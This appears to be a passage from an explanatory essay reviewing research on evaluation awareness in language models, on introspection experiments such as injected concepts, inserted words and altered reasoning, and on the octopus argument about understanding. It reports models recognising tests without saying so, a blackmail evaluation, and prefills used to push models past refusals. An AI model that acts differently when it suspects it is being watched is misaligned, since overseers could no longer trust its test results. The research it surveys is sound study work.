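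The paired probe looks much better, but it may have learned another shortcut. The opening line of a dialogue gives little sign that it comes from a benchmark, so a perfect score suggests that the probe recognised the style of that collection. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote all of the rewritten requests, so the probe could have learned that model's wording. The hidden states contain enough information to sort the four collections, but this doesn't show that they contain a judgement about why somebody wrote a prompt.

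Nayan and colleagues used the same four kinds of prompt to examine how models answer when asked whether a text is a test. The best AUC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on chat transcripts, fell to 0.508, about the level of guessing. Several models that had done well on the transcripts classified nearly anything in benchmark format as a test.

Gemma's hidden states were more stable than its answers when Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The accuracy of its answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on its hidden states for the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. The probe therefore does not depend on exact wording. But rewording a chemistry problem doesn't change its subject, so the probe could be detecting subject matter.

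There is also some evidence that the signal affects output. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers could make it label every real-use prompt as an evaluation, while steering with random directions had no such effect. Steering at a single layer did very little in the three models tested.

### The layer where the signal is easiest to read

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) argues that probes detect evaluation awareness more strongly in larger models, following a smooth power law. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Manek tested this with more sizes from each family. Manek built a probe for every layer of 11 models, using 203 pairs of test and real-use prompts, and scored the probes on the 400 items of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Nguyen and colleagues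 had used. In the table, depth runs from near 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column shows how often each model was right when asked directly; guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Best probe's AUC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
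| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

As model size increases, the probe scores go up and down in Qwen and fall steadily in Gemma. In both families, the best layer tends to come late in smaller models and early in larger ones, although the smallest Qwen model is an exception and the pattern in Gemma depends on one model. Llama doesn't show this pattern.

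Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is accessible from earlier layers. The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model seem to count against this. Its best probe was at a depth of 0.02, which in a 48-layer model means the first layer, and Manek took each hidden state at the *input* to a layer. At the input to the first layer, attention hasn't yet combined any tokens, so a score averaged over those states can depend only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often each appears. Even the direction the probe used could reflect only the answer letters from which Manek built it. An early peak may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the prompts more than how the model represents the distinction.

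Llama 3.2 1B had the best probe score of the 11 models but did no better than chance when asked, although only 60% of its replies were usable. Gemma 2 2B was the most accurate when asked, with an ordinary probe score. Nayan and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between probe scores and answers across their models (−0.11). Manek warns that the layer where a probe works best may not be one where the model uses the signal.

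### Natural language autoencoders

A probe can detect only what a researcher chooses to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that lacks this restriction. It uses three copies of a language model.

1. The first copy, which never changes, reads a text. The researchers save its hidden state *h* for one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
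2. The second copy, the *verbaliser*, receives *h* in place of a token in its prompt and writes a short description in English.
3. The third copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers, *ĥ*.
4. The training program computes the reconstruction error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and adjusts the second and third copies to reduce it.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, since the correct numbers are known. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. If a description leaves out something important about *h*, the reconstructor lacks the information to reproduce it accurately, and the error grows.

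The researchers measure success by comparing the error with that of a system that always guesses the average hidden state:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. A code that only the reconstructor could decode would work just as well, and a verbaliser with no preparation wrote nonsense. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and first trained both copies on these summaries. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to that style. This makes the descriptions readable, but it also means that some of their content could come from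 Claude's account of how models think.

#### Suspicions the model didn't mention

The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. A model did this grading and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

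By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while writing code. The rate was below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them. It was 4% (2 of 50 transcripts) for Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool.

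These percentages are the share of transcripts for which at least one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, not levels of confidence. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, about 26% of transcripts would count. Sampling more descriptions per transcript would raise the rate even if the model stayed the same. The rule can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the model's responses mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did, apparently because the remark was only a small part of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rates between conditions rather than reading them as probabilities.

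They checked in two ways whether the rate changes as expected. First, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a formal question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory and wanted help with the results. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Second, they steered the model towards or away from a state associated with being told it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they steered towards that state and fell when they steered away from it.

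#### Invented details

The descriptions contain false statements, such as that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Another description, of a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any finding by another method. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

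The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as more training improved reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced it by adding a short final stage in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. They also found that the descriptions first got better at revealing when a book was written, then got worse with longer training, even though the reconstruction error kept falling. A low error therefore doesn't guarantee an informative description.

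The same study also has a result that supports the method. Qwen3-8B had to identify a book's period, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text. Its hidden states therefore seem to carry information about a text's source that the model doesn't report well when asked, which is what unspoken evaluation awareness would require.

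### From a signal to a belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their method can detect cases where a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so, though they also state that the model's true belief is unobservable. Researchers know which transcripts came from tests, so they can check whether a signal separates tests from real use, but they have no record of the model's beliefs to check the signal against.

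Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the checks don't close this gap. A hidden state that encoded benchmark formatting, or the artificiality of a prompt, would also differ between tests and real use, respond to steering, and weaken when the prompt was rewritten to be more realistic. For instance, rewriting the chemistry question so that it no longer seemed like a test also removed its lettered options and exam style.

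Their other objection is that the training objective only requires a description to identify a hidden state for the reconstructor, which it can do without correctly explaining what the state does. Suppose a description reads "multiple-choice chemistry question; the model suspects a test". The first half might be enough to rebuild the state. The second half could then be false without making the reconstruction worse, and a verbaliser that had learned to write about models' thoughts might add it anyway. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the text.

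This objection is a good reason not to take a single description literally, but it doesn't explain the difference between 26% and less than 1%. A verbaliser that added suspicions at random would add them to ordinary conversations too. Something in the hidden states makes the descriptions mention tests, but we don't yet know whether it represents the kind of text or the model's own situation.

Some of the graded examples suggest that the model recognised test material, not that it believed it was being tested. The grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness because it named a benchmark, but a person can recognise an old exam question without believing that they are sitting an exam. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so testing was the topic. A description from the blackmail test goes further: "This feels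 like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". It describes the scenario's purpose and refers to the model itself, but nobody can check a statement of this kind.

Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either, because the question lets it combine clues that it may not have combined while working, and its answer can depend on the wording. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but it classified over 89% of them as tests when asked about the interaction's origin. Both answers could be reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks, so it is hard to say which one expresses the model's belief.

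A hidden state should count as a belief that a text is a test only if it responds to different kinds of evidence for that belief. It should appear when a casual message contains a clue that someone planted it, and be absent when a student pastes in real multiple-choice homework. Devbunova's four kinds of prompt come close to this experiment, but the casual test prompts contained no clue to their purpose. A fairer version would add a clue, vary only that clue, and check whether the hidden state and the model's later answers change with it.

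## Noticing words inserted into the model's own output

A model might be expected to have more information about its own answer than about whether a prompt is a test, which depends on someone else's purpose. Researchers can change a word in an answer while the model is writing it, and the software then feeds the altered text back as if the model had generated it.

In someone else's document, a word such as "Tupelo" may get a low probability only because the model lacks information the writer had. Ignorance can't explain a surprising word in the model's own answer, because the software draws each token from the model's probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a million should turn up about once in a million such positions. If "scarf" appears where the model gave it that probability, interference is a much better explanation than it would be in someone else's document.

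The model also has a partial record of what it was about to write, in the hidden states behind its earlier predictions. A transformer's hidden states depend only on the tokens so far, so they would be the same whether the model chose a word or a researcher inserted that same word. The model therefore has no memory of having written a word, and can only detect that a word doesn't match what it was about to write.

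### Four ways to spot an inserted word

In an example from the blogger kindgracekind, Claude starts a reply with "You're absolutely right". If someone changes "right" to "wrong", Claude might continue "to question yourself! You're on the right track." This smooth recovery isn't enough to tell whether Claude detected the change.

The post describes two ways a model could detect an inserted word. It could recognize a change of speaker, like the one between a blog post and its comments. Or it could compare the inserted word, "wrong", with earlier hidden states in which the prediction "right" was forming. A model could also react to odd style, or re-estimate how well the word fits.

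| Explanation | What the model compares | Could another model do it from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Change of speaker | The words on either side of the switch | Yes |
| Odd style | The inserted words and the assistant's usual style | Yes, if it knows that style |
| Improbability | The word and a fresh estimate of what fits | Yes |
| Earlier hidden states | The word and a prediction made before it appeared | No |

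Comparing a word with earlier hidden states is a poor way to detect an insertion when many words were about equally likely, because the inserted word may match the model's prediction as well as its own choice would have. To test whether a model makes this comparison, researchers need to change the hidden states and leave the text alone.

### The word "bread"

Jack Lindsey ran such a test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

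- The description is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- That influence is internal. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify.
- The model represents the fact about its state before putting it into words.

The last criterion excludes a model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because researchers have stimulated that word. Such a model recognises nothing until it has finished the sentence. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this criterion directly, but he asks questions that a model couldn't answer just by having an impulse to say a word.

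In the experiment, Claude read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident.

He then went back and added a direction for "bread" to the hidden states for the sentence before the filled-in answer. With this change, Opus tended to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, it called its own reason bizarre and backed away from it, but with another word it defended its explanation confidently.

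Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and used three controls:

- Adding the direction for an unrelated word tested whether any disturbance would make Claude accept the answer. The effect depended on using the matching word.
- Adding the matching direction *after* the answer, at the follow-up question, didn't have a similar effect.
- Asking Claude to copy out the sentence tested whether the injection had overwritten what it read.

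So Claude's verdict depends on hidden states from before the inserted word, not just the text. The report is wrong about what happened, since Lindsey chose the word, but it matches the altered states. It's less clear whether those states contain a plan. Planting "bread" in the sentence also makes "bread" a more fitting response to it, so Claude could reach the same verdict by making a fresh estimate from the altered states. G. and Lindsey strengthen the evidence for a stored intention in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), where they find that replacing the stored question can reverse a verdict through a path separate from surprise.

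Besides improving prediction, noticing inserted words can help an assistant resist prefills that people use to get it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such prefills.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey's other main test alters the model's hidden states instead of inserting an odd word into the text. He told a model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. For each of 50 words, he recorded the hidden state at the end of the request "Tell me about [word]", subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's hidden states while it answered.

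A trial counted as a success only if the model wrote coherently, named the concept correctly, and said it detected something before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Opus often failed in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With injections in later layers, it sometimes reported noticing the word only after writing it. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

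In this test, injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers. In the "bread" experiment, it worked best just past halfway and didn't work at the two-thirds layer. Detecting an injected concept and disowning an inserted word therefore probably use different mechanisms, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

### A bias towards "yes"

To test whether an injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

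Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got a very different result with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the raw score for "NO" from the raw score for "YES" and counted any rise above the usual difference as a detection. By this measure, the model detected up to 97% of injections. But the same injection that raised the difference by 3.19 for the question about injections raised it by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

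The usual difference was −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 left it at −0.77, and the model still favoured "no" on average. Controls that count only final answers can miss such a shift, because an injection can push a model towards "yes" on a question about breathing underwater without changing its answer. Lindsey's control therefore rules out a large general bias more convincingly than a small one.

Hahami and colleagues then used a task that Llama couldn't solve through such a bias. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Llama picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, provided the injection came in an early layer. It may simply attend to whichever sentence has unusual hidden states, but its answer still depends on something that isn't in the text.

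In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. Only the stored states from the earlier turn could contain evidence of the injection.

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
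| Plain question | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document on how models might introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The researchers also converted the hidden states at each layer into provisional answers. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. The plain question therefore makes the model look much less sensitive than it is.

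In this experiment, the injection barely affected answers to easy factual questions. But on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points, compared with 39 for the question about injection. Under several prompts, answers to these confusing questions shifted more than answers to the question about injection. So an injection has some general effect on answers the model is unsure of. The document's effect doesn't generalize to every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

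### Detecting that something is wrong but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

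The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its response, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially with injections in later layers. They conclude that the model detects that something unusual has happened, and that continued steering then pushes it towards talking about the right concept.

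This fits what the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977, that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour after the fact. Lindsey says that Opus's descriptions of what an injection feels like may also be invented.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could recover the injected concept fairly well from a list of nine. Their model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection raises the probability of related words whether or not the model recognises that anything was injected. That seems right, so naming the concept is poor evidence of introspection.

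Lederman and Mahowald's controls leave some doubt about detection too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into *another* model as into itself. Even at one of the better layers, 29% of the time it said it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time it said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so they still find an effect beyond the bias.

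### The mechanism behind the reports

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the process inside Google's Gemma3-27B. They found "gate" features in later layers that promote the answer "no" by default. In the layers just after the injection, features they call "evidence carriers" respond to the disturbance and suppress these gates. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers suppress mostly the same gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

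Claude 3.5 Haiku handles names in a similar way, refusing by default unless signals of familiarity suppress the refusal. In both cases, the default can be too strong for the signal to change the answer. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%.

They also tested whether the reports come from a single direction in the hidden states that makes the model say "yes". If so, pushing the hidden states one way along a line might trigger a report, but pushing them the opposite way should not. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both pushes triggered reports 23% of the time. This rules out the simplest form of the bias, but a disturbance in almost any direction might still override a default "no". That would also explain some of Qwen's answers about hands and cows.

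The gates are absent from the base model. Base Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested the published stages of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to find out when the ability to detect injections appears. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so zero means the model reported injections just as often when there were none.

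| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −11.5 points |
| Preference training (official version) | +9.8 points |
| Preference training by the researchers | +14.4 points |
| The same, with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 points |

Training on any one of the subject areas the researchers tried was enough, so the examples didn't need to concern introspection. Something about learning to prefer one answer over another seems to produce the ability, or at least to reveal it by suppressing false alarms. Next-token prediction may supply the sensitivity to unusual states, but on this evidence it doesn't produce reliable reports of them.

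### Replacing every "the"

Injected concepts don't occur in ordinary use. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, changed the visible text instead. Each of 19 open-weight models answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested each question with 100 random words and the phrase "Mandela effect" (a false memory that many people share), for 10,100 trials per model and 191,900 in all.

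Nobody told the models about the replacements. Cetoli measured the surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement and compared it with the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. Three of the 19 tested models then judged whether the reply remarked on an odd word ("flagged") and whether it stated that a word had been substituted.

| Model | Rise in surprisal (nats) | Flagged | Stated a substitution |
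|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.38 | 14% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0% |

Surprisal rose in all 19 models when a word was inserted into their output. Flagging rates ranged from 1% to 46% and were only weakly related to the size of the rise. Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. The most common reaction was derailment, in which the reply became incoherent. This happened in 62% to 97% of cases, although many of those replies still contained the right answer. The phrase "Mandela effect", intended as a hint, raised flagging by only 6 percentage points and derailment by 11.

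When models did remark on an inserted word, they usually gave a false explanation. Asked how many days are in a week, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly, and the software then replaced the next "the" in its output with "rowboat". The model apologised: "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" Gemma 3 27B claimed that it had written the inserted word "scarf" to be playful. Another model attributed the inserted word to a typo in the user's question.

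These excuses make sense as predictions. In ordinary text, a stray word is nearly always the writer's own slip or joke, and hardly ever something another person inserted while the sentence was being written. A model could therefore detect the odd word and still give the wrong cause. Testing models that have been told tampering is possible would show how much of the failure comes from assuming that the writer produced the word.

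The design also makes a correct report difficult to write, because the software keeps replacing "the" in the model's remarks. Qwen2.5-32B came close when it wrote "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The rate of less than 0.1% is therefore a poor measure of what a model could report about a single change.

The rise in surprisal is easier to interpret, but some of it could reflect where "the" tends to occur, because Cetoli compared a few tokens after each replacement with a whole clean answer. Any reader would also become less certain after finding "scarf" in place of "the". The rise shows that the replacement affected the model's later predictions, but not that the model compared it with what it had been about to write. The models were also fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and Cetoli ran several of them at reduced numerical precision.

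### Opinions the model didn't hold

Stronger models are better at noticing inserted text when asked directly. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

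When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. The wording of the question strongly affects the rate, as it does with injected concepts. A stronger prompt raised the rate for inserted reasoning to 95%.

Opus also often returned to its original preference without identifying the insertion. Across all the models, disowning the text and returning to the original preference were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08). Odd style mostly affected whether a model disowned the text, while an opposing opinion mostly affected whether it returned to its original preference. A model may return to that preference because the inserted text conflicts with it, so this behaviour isn't good evidence that the model recognised the text as someone else's.

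Some apparent self-recognition came from stray formatting. The testing software had left hidden tags in messages written by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue to who wrote the text. Removing the tags changed its answers substantially. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded.

### Altered reasoning

To study reasoning models, researchers often edit the text the models write before answering. In November 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B noticed such edits while solving mathematics problems. The models rarely flagged the edits, but were more likely to do so when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

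Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, which tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B. They altered half of the reasoning traces and warned the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

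How well the models could locate a change depended on its type. On one set of exam questions, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. An irrelevant step is odd in its context, like the pizza sentence, but a good paraphrase fits, so a model could find it only by knowing how it would have worded the step itself.

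Models can recover from edits without reporting them. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* finds that reasoning models usually recover from several kinds of disruption to their reasoning, and that larger models recover better. A model can return to a sound argument without identifying what caused the disruption.

Napa and colleagues also gave each model reasoning written by a different model. If a model used special knowledge of its own reasoning, it should have detected changes to that reasoning more often than changes to another model's. No model showed a significant difference, and some scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot faulty reasoning.

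Siyuan Song and colleagues propose that a self-report is introspective only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with no more computation. Lindsey finds this definition persuasive. By that standard, the reasoning models showed no introspection, and disowning "bread" is only weak evidence of it, since another model could probably tell from the conversation that the word was a strange reply. Opus's change of verdict after Lindsey planted the concept is much better evidence, because an outsider could not have learned from the conversation that he had planted it.

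## Whether training on prediction can produce understanding

A model has to tell text that fits from text that doesn't to notice a planted sentence or an irrelevant step in an argument. Some people take this as a sign that the model understands what it reads, while others see only skilled pattern matching. They often agree about what the model does but disagree about what "understanding" requires.

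### Four senses of understanding

| Sense | What it requires | Is detecting anomalies evidence of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable competence | Handling a subject correctly in many varied cases | Yes |
| Internal model | Hidden states that track the subject and guide the output | Yes, if no shortcut would detect the anomaly |
| Reference | A connection between words and the things they stand for | Hardly, if the anomaly is in text alone |
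| Conscious grasp | An experience of understanding | No |

A pharmacist who understands doses should notice one that is ten times too high and leave the correct ones alone. The same test of competence works for a language model, but evidence of an internal model is harder to get. Most illegal Othello moves look like ordinary moves, so a network has to keep track of the board to recognise them. But it can detect a sentence about pizza in an essay about startups from the words "figs" and "prosciutto" alone.

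Spam filters detect anomalous messages too, and hardly anyone thinks they experience anything. So anomaly detection alone isn't evidence of consciousness, and the arguments below are about the other three senses.

### The octopus

The best-known argument against understanding comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) It applies to any system trained only to predict text:

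1. A language model learns only from form, such as marks on a page.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn this relation.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller use the term *communicative intent* for what a speaker is trying to achieve, which lies outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to work out that the speaker wants a particular window open.

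Their main illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. O knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A talked about ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

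The story combines a claim about reference, that O couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, with a claim about competence, that O would eventually write something useless. The first is plausible, but the second looks less plausible now. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice about bears. Post-training might explain that, but GPT-3, a base model, could already do small sums. According to a comment on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay about this debate, Bender and Koller had claimed in their paper that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals".

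Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help O, the octopus in their thought experiment, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and responses. This assumes that O can only memorise. Othello-GPT made legal moves in games with an opening that was missing from its training data, so a predictor can learn something more general than a list of memorised games.

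O could also detect anomalies. Suppose a third castaway taps the cable and sends A one message in B's name. O has learned to predict B, so it might well notice that the message doesn't sound like B, even without knowing what a coconut looks like. O couldn't tell if B falsely reported holding a mango, but neither could A, who can't see B's island. Since O could have remarked that the pizza sentence was out of place, Opus's doing so is poor evidence about whether it knows what words refer to.

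### Whether meaning needs reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 2 in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They favour the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the way it relates to other concepts. Nobody can point to a debt, for example, but a person understands the word by knowing that a debtor owes something to a creditor, that payment ends the debt, and that the creditor can forgive it. A model whose internal states related to each other in the same ways would share much of that meaning.

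"Meaning without reference in large language models" argues that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, though not necessarily all of it. It also argues that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to settle the question, because the model's architecture, training data and objective can't settle it. Probing and patching are methods for examining those internal states.

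Conceptual role doesn't fully determine what a concept refers to, because the same relations can fit more than one thing. Othello-GPT learned which squares are next to each other, but a mirror image of the board has the same neighbours and the same legal moves. The lists of moves don't determine which version is right, or whether the board is made of wood or pixels. The network therefore has an internal model of the game that isn't tied to any physical board. This matters little for a concept like "debt", which is defined mostly by its relations to other concepts, and rather more for "mango", which also depends on how the fruit looks and tastes.

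### Whether form carries enough information

Bender and Koller use the Java programming language as a simpler test of premise 3. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without showing it what any of the programs do, and then asking it what a program outputs. They admit that the test is unfair because the training data lacks the information the test requires, and say that this is their point.

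Bender and Koller respond to others' point that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. They accept that a model could learn from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. It's not clear why the model would need that help. When a training document contains a unit test, the model has to predict the expected output as it does any other token. Working out what the program returns helps it give that token a higher probability, which lowers the loss even if the model has no label for unit tests. Ordinary text is similar, because it contains many records of what happened when somebody did something.

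William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen attack premise 3 more formally in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ann has three cats" entails "Ann has a pet". The proof assumes that speakers try to be informative and avoid repeating themselves. Once someone has written *x*, adding a sentence *y* that *x* entails is as pointless as writing *y* twice. So if *x* entails *y*, a perfect model of such speakers satisfies

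P(*y* | *x*) / P(stop | *x*) = P(*y* | *y*) / P(stop | *y*)

where "stop" means that the text ends.

Suppose a speaker who has just said "Ann has a pet" is 0.001 times as likely to repeat the sentence as to stop (the numbers here are invented). If the ratio for "Ann has a pet" is also 0.001 after "Ann has three cats", then "Ann has three cats" entails "Ann has a pet". The ratio for "Ann has a dog" might be 0.05 after "Ann has three cats" but 0.001 after itself, so "Ann has three cats" does not entail "Ann has a dog". A researcher could find this out from probabilities alone, without knowing what a cat is.

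In a 2024 follow-up, Merrill and colleagues tried a similar test on language models. It identified entailment well above chance on many datasets, but in the *opposite* direction from the theory. They traced the reversal to redundancy in how real speakers use language, such as restating a point while explaining it, which the proof had ignored. So the original theory was wrong about how people write, but text statistics still carried information about which sentences follow from which. Entailment is a relation between sentences, not between a sentence and the world, so the result weakens premise 3 without showing that models acquire reference.

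### Stochastic parrots

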